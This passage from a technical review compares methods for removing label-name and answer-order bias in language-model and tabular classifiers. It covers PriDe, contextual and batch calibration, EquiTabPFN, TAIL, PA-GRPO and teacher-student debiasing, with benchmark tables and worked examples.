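With 15% more computation than a single run, PriDe achieved over 60% of rotation's reduction in imbalance, but less than a quarter of rotation's gain in accuracy.

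The larger gains in the middle rows come mostly from rotation. PriDe has to run the sampled questions in all four rotations, and it averages the results to answer them. Without demonstrations, averaging on 40% of the questions would add about 0.4 × 5.7 = 2.3 of the 2.9 points. The remaining 0.6 points come from the 60% of questions that PriDe only corrects, so those improve by about 1 point, compared with 5.7 for the ones it rotates.

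Zheng and colleagues compared the methods at equal compute budgets by applying rotation, or all 24 orders of the four options, to only some of the questions. At an average of 1.15 runs per question, running all 24 orders could cover fewer than 1% of the questions. At low budgets, PriDe's predictions were more balanced and more accurate than those of either method. Its advantage is therefore that it needs less compute, and an engineer who can run the full rotation on every question gets more accurate answers that way.

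The two methods also change different answers. On MMLU, PriDe changed 11.8% of LLaMA-30B's answers and rotation changed 24.6%. Of the answers PriDe changed, 31% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong. For rotation, the shares were 41% and 24%. PriDe mostly replaced uncertain answers with the model's second choice, while rotation also changed answers the model had given with high confidence.

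Correcting for label preference can make the imbalance worse when it is already small. Llama-2-70B had one of the smallest imbalances on MMLU, and PriDe raised it from 4.1 to 5.7. An average preference can be wrong for many individual questions, and the resulting errors may outweigh a small bias.

The estimate was similar whether it used 2% or 20% of the questions, and an estimate from one subject area usually reduced the imbalance in another. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the areas were very different. Transfer was a little worse with five demonstrations, probably because each area had its own demonstrations, which introduced their own preferences. A few-shot classifier should therefore use an estimate made with its actual prompt.

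### Letters, positions and the option of removing letters

PriDe's estimate combines the preference for a letter with the preference for its position. PriDe can remove both without separating them, as long as A always stays first.

Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letters reduced the imbalance in most models, which is their main evidence that the letters cause it. On MMLU the average reduction was 6.4 points. But some models would still need a correction, because a pronounced imbalance remained in LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, and in Llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Removing the letters also changed how answers were chosen. With letters, the open models chose the most probable letter. Without them, the program compared the probabilities of whole answer texts, adjusted for length. This change may also have affected the imbalance.

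Zheng and colleagues advise against removing the letters because doing so usually lowers accuracy. Their averages support this for prompts without demonstrations, where accuracy fell by 2.1 to 7.0 points on three benchmarks. With five demonstrations, average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the advice seems too strong for few-shot prompts.

Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias did not reduce its imbalance on MMLU, which was 6.1 with this instruction and 5.5 with the ordinary prompt.

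### Names of several tokens

Contextual calibration can fail badly when the label names differ in length, because it divides one product of token probabilities by another. Suppose a real question makes every token of every name 1.5 times as probable as "N/A" does, simply because the prompt looks more natural. A one-token name then scores 1.5 and a three-token name scores 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, so the method picks the longer name whatever the question is about.

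Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense measured this failure. On Banking77, Llama 3.1 (8B) had a macro-F1 of 37.8 out of 100 without correction and 0.1 with contextual calibration.

Their remedy, normalised contextual calibration, adjusts each name for its length before dividing:

```
score(name) = P(name | input)^(1/n) / average of P(name | content-free input)^(1/n)
```

Here n is the number of tokens in the name. The average covers five content-free inputs: an empty string, a space, "N/A", "[MASK]" and "Lorem ipsum". In the earlier example of Yahoo questions, "Health" had a probability of 0.10, and "Business & Finance" had 0.35 after the adjustment for length. Suppose the content-free averages are 0.08 and 0.40. The scores are then 1.25 and 0.88, and "Health" ranks first because the high figure for "Business & Finance" had little to do with the question.

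With this method, Llama 3.1 scored 59.5 on Banking77. The method beat the next best one by an average of 6.9 to 8.8 points over eight datasets, depending on the model. It did worse than no correction on the two datasets with the fewest classes, lowering Llama's score from 83.8 to 78.0 on news topics and from 42.3 to 38.2 on film reviews sorted into five grades.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used only five demonstrations in total, which were enough to show every name in the two small tasks but at most five of the 77 classes in Banking77. The correction may therefore have helped mainly by making up for missing demonstrations, and it should help less when the prompt shows every class.

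### Tests from 2026

Guo and Yuan tested several corrections on their five models, using eight alternating demonstrations. Of the 86 combinations of model and word pair they could test, 45 had collapsed.

| Correction | Source of the threshold | Collapsed cases brought back into balance |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Three content-free inputs | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | 16 of 45 |
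| Pointwise mutual information | The same query without demonstrations | 4 of 45 |
| Batch calibration | The average of the 200 queries | 45 of 45 |

Contextual calibration usually failed because it underestimated the model's label preference. In the 38 most severe cases, the model always favoured the same word on content-free inputs as on real queries, but the correction never worked when the content-free preference was less than 55% of the average log-odds on real queries. For example, if the log-odds average +6 on real queries and are +3 on "N/A", subtracting 3 leaves an average of +3, and the model still gives nearly every query the same answer. The estimate also fell further short as demonstrations were added. With the labels positive/negative, calibration kept LLaDA-Base balanced up to 16 demonstrations, but by 24 the model was again answering "positive" to everything.

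The correction based on pointwise mutual information measures how much the demonstrations raise or lower a name's log-odds for the query. It cannot remove a preference that the demonstrations themselves create. It also subtracts any useful information in the model's prediction without demonstrations. It broke 5 of the 41 cases that had been working, possibly for this reason, while contextual calibration broke 2.

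Batch calibration's perfect score for balance is weak evidence that it works. Half the queries belonged to each class, and subtracting the average from log-odds that spread evenly around it leaves about half of them above zero, even if they are pure noise. Accuracy is a better measure, and batch calibration restored it in 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the log-odds contained no usable information about the query after the average was subtracted, so the prompt needed different label names or demonstrations.

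The gap between the methods was wider with four news topics, where batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases and contextual calibration repaired only 49. Guo and Yuan also tried normalised contextual calibration on two-class cases, many with label names of unequal length, and it repaired none of the 15 that had collapsed.

All these results concern log-odds from a single pass, as in an ordinary classifier. When Guo and Yuan applied contextual calibration during the rounds in which the diffusion models fill in their answers, it repaired only 4 of 96 cases, though some of the 96 had needed no repair.

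Wang and colleagues tested whether two corrections, PriDe and contextual calibration, make predictions more stable when the label assignment changes. They used Qwen3-8B on five datasets of ordered classes, with both the usual number scale and the reversed one. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with standard deviations across datasets and sets of demonstrations in brackets.

| Correction | Accuracy | Label-order flip rate |
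|---|---|---|
| PriDe | +0.9 (1.3) | +0.7 (1.5) |
| Contextual calibration | −2.9 (4.7) | +3.3 (4.6) |

Neither method lowered the flip rate, which was about 13% without correction. The changes were smaller than the standard deviations, so the results do not show that the corrections raised it either.

The test was not entirely fair to PriDe. Wang and colleagues estimated the preference from ten inputs and two assignments, whereas the original method uses a full cycle of assignments. "Neutral" keeps the number 3 when a five-grade scale is reversed, so the model will seem to prefer 3 if several of the ten inputs happen to be neutral. The correction will then lower the probability of 3, which is the right answer for every neutral sentence. Contextual calibration avoids this flaw because it used a separate "N/A" run for each assignment, but it did no better.

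### When to correct and when to average

A correction subtracts the same amount for every input, whereas averaging can also remove a preference that differs between inputs. For example, a model may tend to answer 5 to enthusiastic sentences and 1 to hostile ones. Averaging over a full cycle of relabellings cancels this tendency, but subtracting a constant cannot, because the tendency favours different labels for different sentences. This could explain why the corrections did not reduce the flips on reversed scales. It is also consistent with Ok and colleagues' finding that PriDe stopped far fewer answers from flipping than averaging did.

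A correction is preferable to averaging when the label names mean something. Averaging over a swap of "positive" and "negative" removes the evidence that the words' meanings give about a review. A correction subtracts only the part of the model's preference for a word that is the same for all reviews, so it keeps the useful part that depends on the review.

When the label names are neutral, the relabelling test described earlier can help choose a correction. If the answers on flipped inputs mostly go to one letter, as with Model Y, moving the threshold should help. If they divide evenly between the letters, as with Model X, there is no overall preference to remove, but averaging may still help if the flips come from preferences that vary between reviews.

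Corrections need probabilities, or enough repeated samples to estimate them. If a service returns only text and sampling costs too much, counting votes over relabellings is the practical choice, at least with three or more classes. Averaging is also better when the class mix changes often and there are no labelled examples, although PriDe with neutral names works in this case too. When there are many inputs and each extra run is expensive, a correction is the natural first step.

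For a two-class filter with a few hundred labelled inputs, the simplest correction may also be the best. The engineer runs those inputs through the finished prompt, sets the threshold halfway between the average log-odds of the two classes, and checks it on inputs not used to set it. This measures the preference on real texts, so it avoids the weakness of calibrating on "N/A", and it does not depend on the class mix. The engineer has to set the threshold again whenever the model, the label names or the demonstrations change.

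An engineer limited to two or three runs per input can combine the approaches. Zheng and colleagues estimated the preference from 5% of the questions, averaged over two or three rotations on some of the others, and applied the PriDe correction to the rest. This gave better balance than using the same amount of compute on the partial rotations alone.

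## Models built or trained to ignore the label assignment

Averaging and bias correction adjust a model's output without changing the model. A developer can instead change the model so that the label assignment has little or no effect on its predictions. This approach is most developed in classifiers for tables and time series. These classifiers also use in-context learning, but their class labels are just numbers, so relabelling can't destroy any ordinary meaning.

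### Exact equivariance and the limits of a cycle

Let Y be the labels of the examples, f(Y) the probabilities that the model gives the class numbers for a new input, and s a relabelling. In this notation, equivariance to relabelling means that

```
undo s( f( s(Y) ) ) = f(Y)        for every relabelling s
```

Averaging over a set S of relabellings turns any model f into a new classifier:

```
F(Y) = average over all s in S of  undo s( f( s(Y) ) )
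```

If a user numbers the classes differently from the start, by a relabelling t, the averaged classifier runs the model on the assignments s(t(Y)) instead of s(Y). If S contains all K! relabellings, these are the same assignments in another order, so the average is the same and F is exactly equivariant. If S contains only the cyclic shifts, equivariance is guaranteed only when t is also a cyclic shift.

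With three classes, for example, swapping two of the numbers replaces one cycle with its reverse, and the two cycles can give different results, as they did for the invented message "Where is my parcel?".

### Averaging in TabPFN

TabPFN is a neural network that classifies rows of a table using other, labelled rows as examples. Its predictions can change when the classes are renumbered, which *EquiTabPFN* (Arbel, Salinas and Hutter, 2025) attributes to the network's design. TabPFN has a fixed number of class slots, each with its own learned weights, so renumbering a class from 1 to 2 changes which weights are applied to it.

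In a small demonstration, TabPFN was given nine points on a grid, each from a different class, with the classes numbered in three different ways. The regions it assigned to the classes changed considerably with the numbering, and those assigned by its successor, TabPFNv2, changed even more.

TabPFN's developers reduce the effect of the label assignment by averaging predictions over a random sample of relabellings, because running every possible relabelling is impractical with many classes. Arbel and colleagues found that tasks with more classes needed more random relabellings to reach the same consistency.

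They also prove that averaging over all assignments cannot increase the model's expected loss, assuming that no label assignment is more natural than another and that the loss is convex and treats all classes alike. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class, is one such loss.

Averaging a model's probabilities over any set of label assignments, including a single cycle, gives a loss no higher than the mean loss of the individual runs. The same is true of averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling. For example, suppose there are two classes, and the right one gets a probability of 0.8 under one assignment and 0.4 under the other. The losses are 0.22 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.57. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. Averaging the log-probabilities and rescaling gives 0.62 and a loss of 0.48.

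This guarantee does not cover accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and the right one gets a probability of 0.55 in one run and 0.30 in another. The first run predicts the right class, but the average of 0.425 predicts the wrong one, even though its loss is lower than the mean loss of the two runs. The comparison with the original model also depends on the second assumption, which fails when label names have a meaning of their own or the classes have a natural order. Arbel and colleagues found such an order in 5 of their 86 datasets.

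### EquiTabPFN

Arbel and colleagues built EquiTabPFN, a model that is equivariant in a single run. For each row of the table, it makes one token for the features and one for each class. Each class token is a learned vector, the same for all classes, multiplied by 1 if the row belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. In the new row, whose class is unknown, every class gets the same placeholder.

The network then alternates between comparing the tokens within a row and corresponding tokens across rows. To make a prediction, it averages the known labels, giving more weight to similar rows, and passes each class's result through the same small network. No parameter is tied to a particular class number, so renumbering the classes only renumbers the predictions.

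Training took four days on one A100 graphics processor and used artificial tabular datasets with at most ten classes. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on real datasets. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, is trained afresh on each dataset.

| Model | Up to 10 classes (76 datasets) | More than 10 classes (10 datasets) | Seconds per dataset, more than 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
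| EquiTabPFN | 83.7 | 77.0 | 0.4 |
| TabPFN | 83.4 | 73.9 | 0.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 85.7 | 74.5 | 2.8 |
| TabPFNv2, retrained on the public training data | 80.8 | 67.3 | 2.8 |
| XGBoost | 82.7 | 80.7 | 12.6 |

With up to ten classes, EquiTabPFN was only 0.3 points more accurate than TabPFN, which is less than the standard error. TabPFNv2 did better, but its training data are not public, and the retrained version did worse than EquiTabPFN.

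The advantage was larger on tasks with more than ten classes, which the older models can handle only by splitting them into smaller tasks. Even there the evidence is limited, because it comes from ten datasets with standard errors of about two points. The main benefits of built-in equivariance are therefore consistent answers and the ability to handle new numbers of classes.

For a table with 2,000 rows and ten classes, EquiTabPFN needed about 7.5 times as much computation as one run of TabPFN. That much computation would be enough to average TabPFN over seven relabellings, though the average would not be exactly equivariant.

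### Shuffled class numbers and random codes

A less compute-intensive approach is to shuffle the class numbers during training, so that no number acquires a fixed meaning. Fang and colleagues trained ChorusTIC, their time-series classifier, this way, and averaging over relabellings at prediction time still improved its accuracy. ChorusTIC averages each prediction over 32 runs, which combine eight cyclic relabellings with four random selections of sensor channels. Without the relabellings, the same trained model's mean accuracy on 30 datasets fell from 72.27% to 71.38%.

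This is modest evidence that shuffling in training does not remove all label preference. The comparison was between 32 runs and 4, so part of the 0.89-point difference may come simply from combining more runs.

Eight shifts also form complete cycles only when the number of classes divides eight. With three classes, the published formula uses two of the assignments three times each and the third twice. If the preference adds a fixed amount to each name's raw score, each class keeps an offset one eighth as large as the preference for the name it was given least often. Six or nine runs would cancel this offset completely.

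In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) present TAIL, a model that uses random labels in both training and prediction. For each task, TAIL randomly assigns each class a different code from a large dictionary of learned codes and attaches these codes to the examples. It then finds the best-scoring code for the new input and translates it back into a class. Every class is equally likely to get any code, so renumbering the classes leaves the probability of each prediction unchanged. Woerner et al. call this property equivariance in distribution.

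TAIL's random codes prevent any class from being favoured on average, which is a weaker property than exact equivariance. If TAIL draws codes 17 and 52 for two classes and is slightly biased toward 17, a borderline image goes to whichever class has code 17, so the answer for that image depends on the draw. Random codes thus turn a systematic bias into noise without reducing the number of flips. Fixing the random draw makes the answers repeatable, but they may then depend on the class numbers again. Averaging over several draws would reduce the noise.

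Random codes help a model handle unfamiliar tasks. Woerner and colleagues trained TAIL on tasks with at most five classes, but with one example per class it did better than the other methods they tested on tasks with up to about 70 classes. Although they trained it only on images, it classified film reviews with 89.6% accuracy from five examples per class. A simple linear classifier fitted to the same text features reached 89.3%.

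### Training language models on arbitrary label names

EquiTabPFN's design is hard to apply to the label names of a language model. The words "positive", "A" and "foo" each have their own learned vector, and treating them all alike would discard the meaning of "positive". The effect of the order of answer options is easier to remove. Egressy and Stühmer, cited by Arbel and colleagues, modify the attention mechanism so that a language model's answer doesn't depend on that order.

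Training can make a model depend less on label names without removing their meaning. An early example, *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023), fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts in which arbitrary symbols such as foo and bar replaced the ordinary label names. These symbols give no clue to the task, so the model has to learn it from the demonstrations.

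The tuned models did better on new tasks, especially when the prompt had no instructions or meaningful label names. They also followed swapped labels much more often. This training covers the label names themselves, which is what a few-shot classifier needs. But a model that learns more from its demonstrations may still favour one symbol over another, so an engineer would have to test for that.

### Rewarding the same answer in every order

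More recent training methods mostly deal with answer options. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make its better-rewarded answers more likely. Standard GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. The paper's version, PA-GRPO, compares answers to the same question with its options in different orders.

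Each four-option question was presented in five orders (the four rotations and one reversal), with eight answers sampled in each, so it required 40 generated answers every time it came up in training. When the task was to choose the better of two texts, there were two orders and 16 answers. The questions selected for training were ones on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had changed its answer when the order changed.

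An answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A consistency reward adds another +1 if the answer agrees with the most common choice among all 40 answers, and −1 otherwise. The total also includes small rewards for length and format. The table leaves these out and shows how the total depends on the weight of the consistency reward.

| Answer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 (the default) | Weight 2 |
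|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the most common choice | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Right, but not the most common choice | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, but the most common choice | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, and not the most common choice | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

When most answers agree on a wrong option, the default weight rewards that option as much as the right one. A weight of 2 rewards it more, so training can make the model consistently wrong. However, raising the weight from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.5 points on the three multiple-choice tests.

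The next table gives accuracy and then consistency for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both in percent. For the multiple-choice tests, consistency is the share of all 24 orders that produced the most common answer. For MT-Bench, where the model judges two texts, it is the share of pairs for which the model made the same choice in both orders.

| Test | Untrained, reasoning first | GRPO | PA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
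| MT-Bench | 68.7 / 68.2 | 75.7 / 80.6 | 77.6 / 88.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.6 / 84.2 | 89.0 / 92.1 | 89.3 / 92.9 |
| TinyMMLU | 62.4 / 74.3 | 67.3 / 77.9 | 67.9 / 81.9 |
| GPQA | 24.5 / 53.9 | 29.5 / 55.6 | 32.1 / 57.2 |

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues mainly compare a model trained with PA-GRPO, which reasons before answering, with an untrained model that answers directly. This makes the gains from training look larger. Compared with an untrained model that also reasons, PA-GRPO raised accuracy by about 5 to 9 points. Ordinary GRPO produced most of this gain with the same questions in the same orders. PA-GRPO's special treatment of order mainly improved consistency, by 0.8 to 7.4 points.

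Averaging still helped after training with PA-GRPO. On TinyMMLU, the trained model answered 67.9% of questions correctly with a single order of the answer options and 75.0% with a majority vote over all 24 orders. On ARC-Challenge, voting raised accuracy from 89.3% to 92.6%.

The learned consistency may also depend on the format used in training, where the letters stayed in alphabetical order while the options moved. When only the letters moved, accuracy was 80.7% instead of 89.3% on ARC-Challenge and 22.0% instead of 32.1% on GPQA. Out-of-order letters may be harder for any model, but the lower accuracy is still a reason not to assume that the consistency carries over to other formats. PA-GRPO trains on answer options and pairs of texts, not on label names in demonstrations, so it's uncertain how much it would help a few-shot classifier.

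### Teaching a small model the averaged answers

Training can also replace averaging at every prediction with a one-time preparation. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, averaged a large teacher model's probabilities over all orders of the answer options and trained a small student model to reproduce the result from a single order. The method needs example inputs but no correct answers.

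Their measurements of the teacher, Llama-2-7B, help explain why a simpler correction would not have been enough, since most of the model's letter preference varied from question to question. On RACE++, a set of reading exams, it answered 61.2% of the questions correctly with the answer options in one order and 68.3% with all 24 orders averaged. A single fixed correction for letter preference reached only 61.9%, while a separate correction for each question, estimated from all 24 orders, reached 66.7%.

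They tried a plain student, which sees only the question and its options, and a correcting student, which also sees one answer from the teacher. The table shows results for the strongest type of student, which has 330 million parameters. The second task was to decide which of two summaries is more coherent, with the 11-billion-parameter model FlanT5-11B as the teacher. Sensitivity is the average share of probability that moves to other options when the order changes.

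| | Reading exams, accuracy (%) | Sensitivity | Summaries, accuracy (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2 | 0.67 | 61.6 | 0.42 |
| Teacher, all orders averaged | 68.3 | 0 | 68.9 | 0 |
| Plain student | 47.9 | 0.11 | 65.1 | 0.04 |
| Correcting student | 68.1 | 0.25 | 66.1 | 0.03 |

On the summaries, the plain student beat the teacher's single run with much less computation. The reading exams were too hard for the plain student, and the three other types of plain student scored about 27%, close to chance. The correcting student nearly matched the averaged teacher on the exams, but its answers still depended noticeably on the order.

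Training the student took one to two hours per run on one graphics processor. Running the teacher can take far more computation. The correcting student needed about 30,000 training questions to match the averaged teacher on the exams, and running the teacher on 24 orders of each question takes about 720,000 runs. The summaries needed only 2,000 examples in two orders, or 4,000 runs. When the teacher returned only text, 32 sampled answers per exam question were enough.

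Training a correcting student saves computation only if it is used on enough inputs. The student still needs one teacher run per input, so it saves three runs per input compared with averaging over four rotations. It would take 240,000 inputs to recover the 720,000 runs used to compute the teacher's averages over 24 orders. If those averages came from four rotations instead, 40,000 inputs would be enough, although the student might then learn slightly worse answers.

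Liusie and colleagues trained their students on answer options and pairs of summaries, not on label names. Their method should be easier to apply to a few-shot classifier whose classes never change. An engineer can run a set of unlabelled inputs through the full cycle of relabellings once and train a small classifier on the averaged probabilities. Each output of that classifier represents a class directly, so there are no label names to bias its predictions. It will still learn any errors that remain after averaging, and the engineer has to retrain it whenever the classes change.
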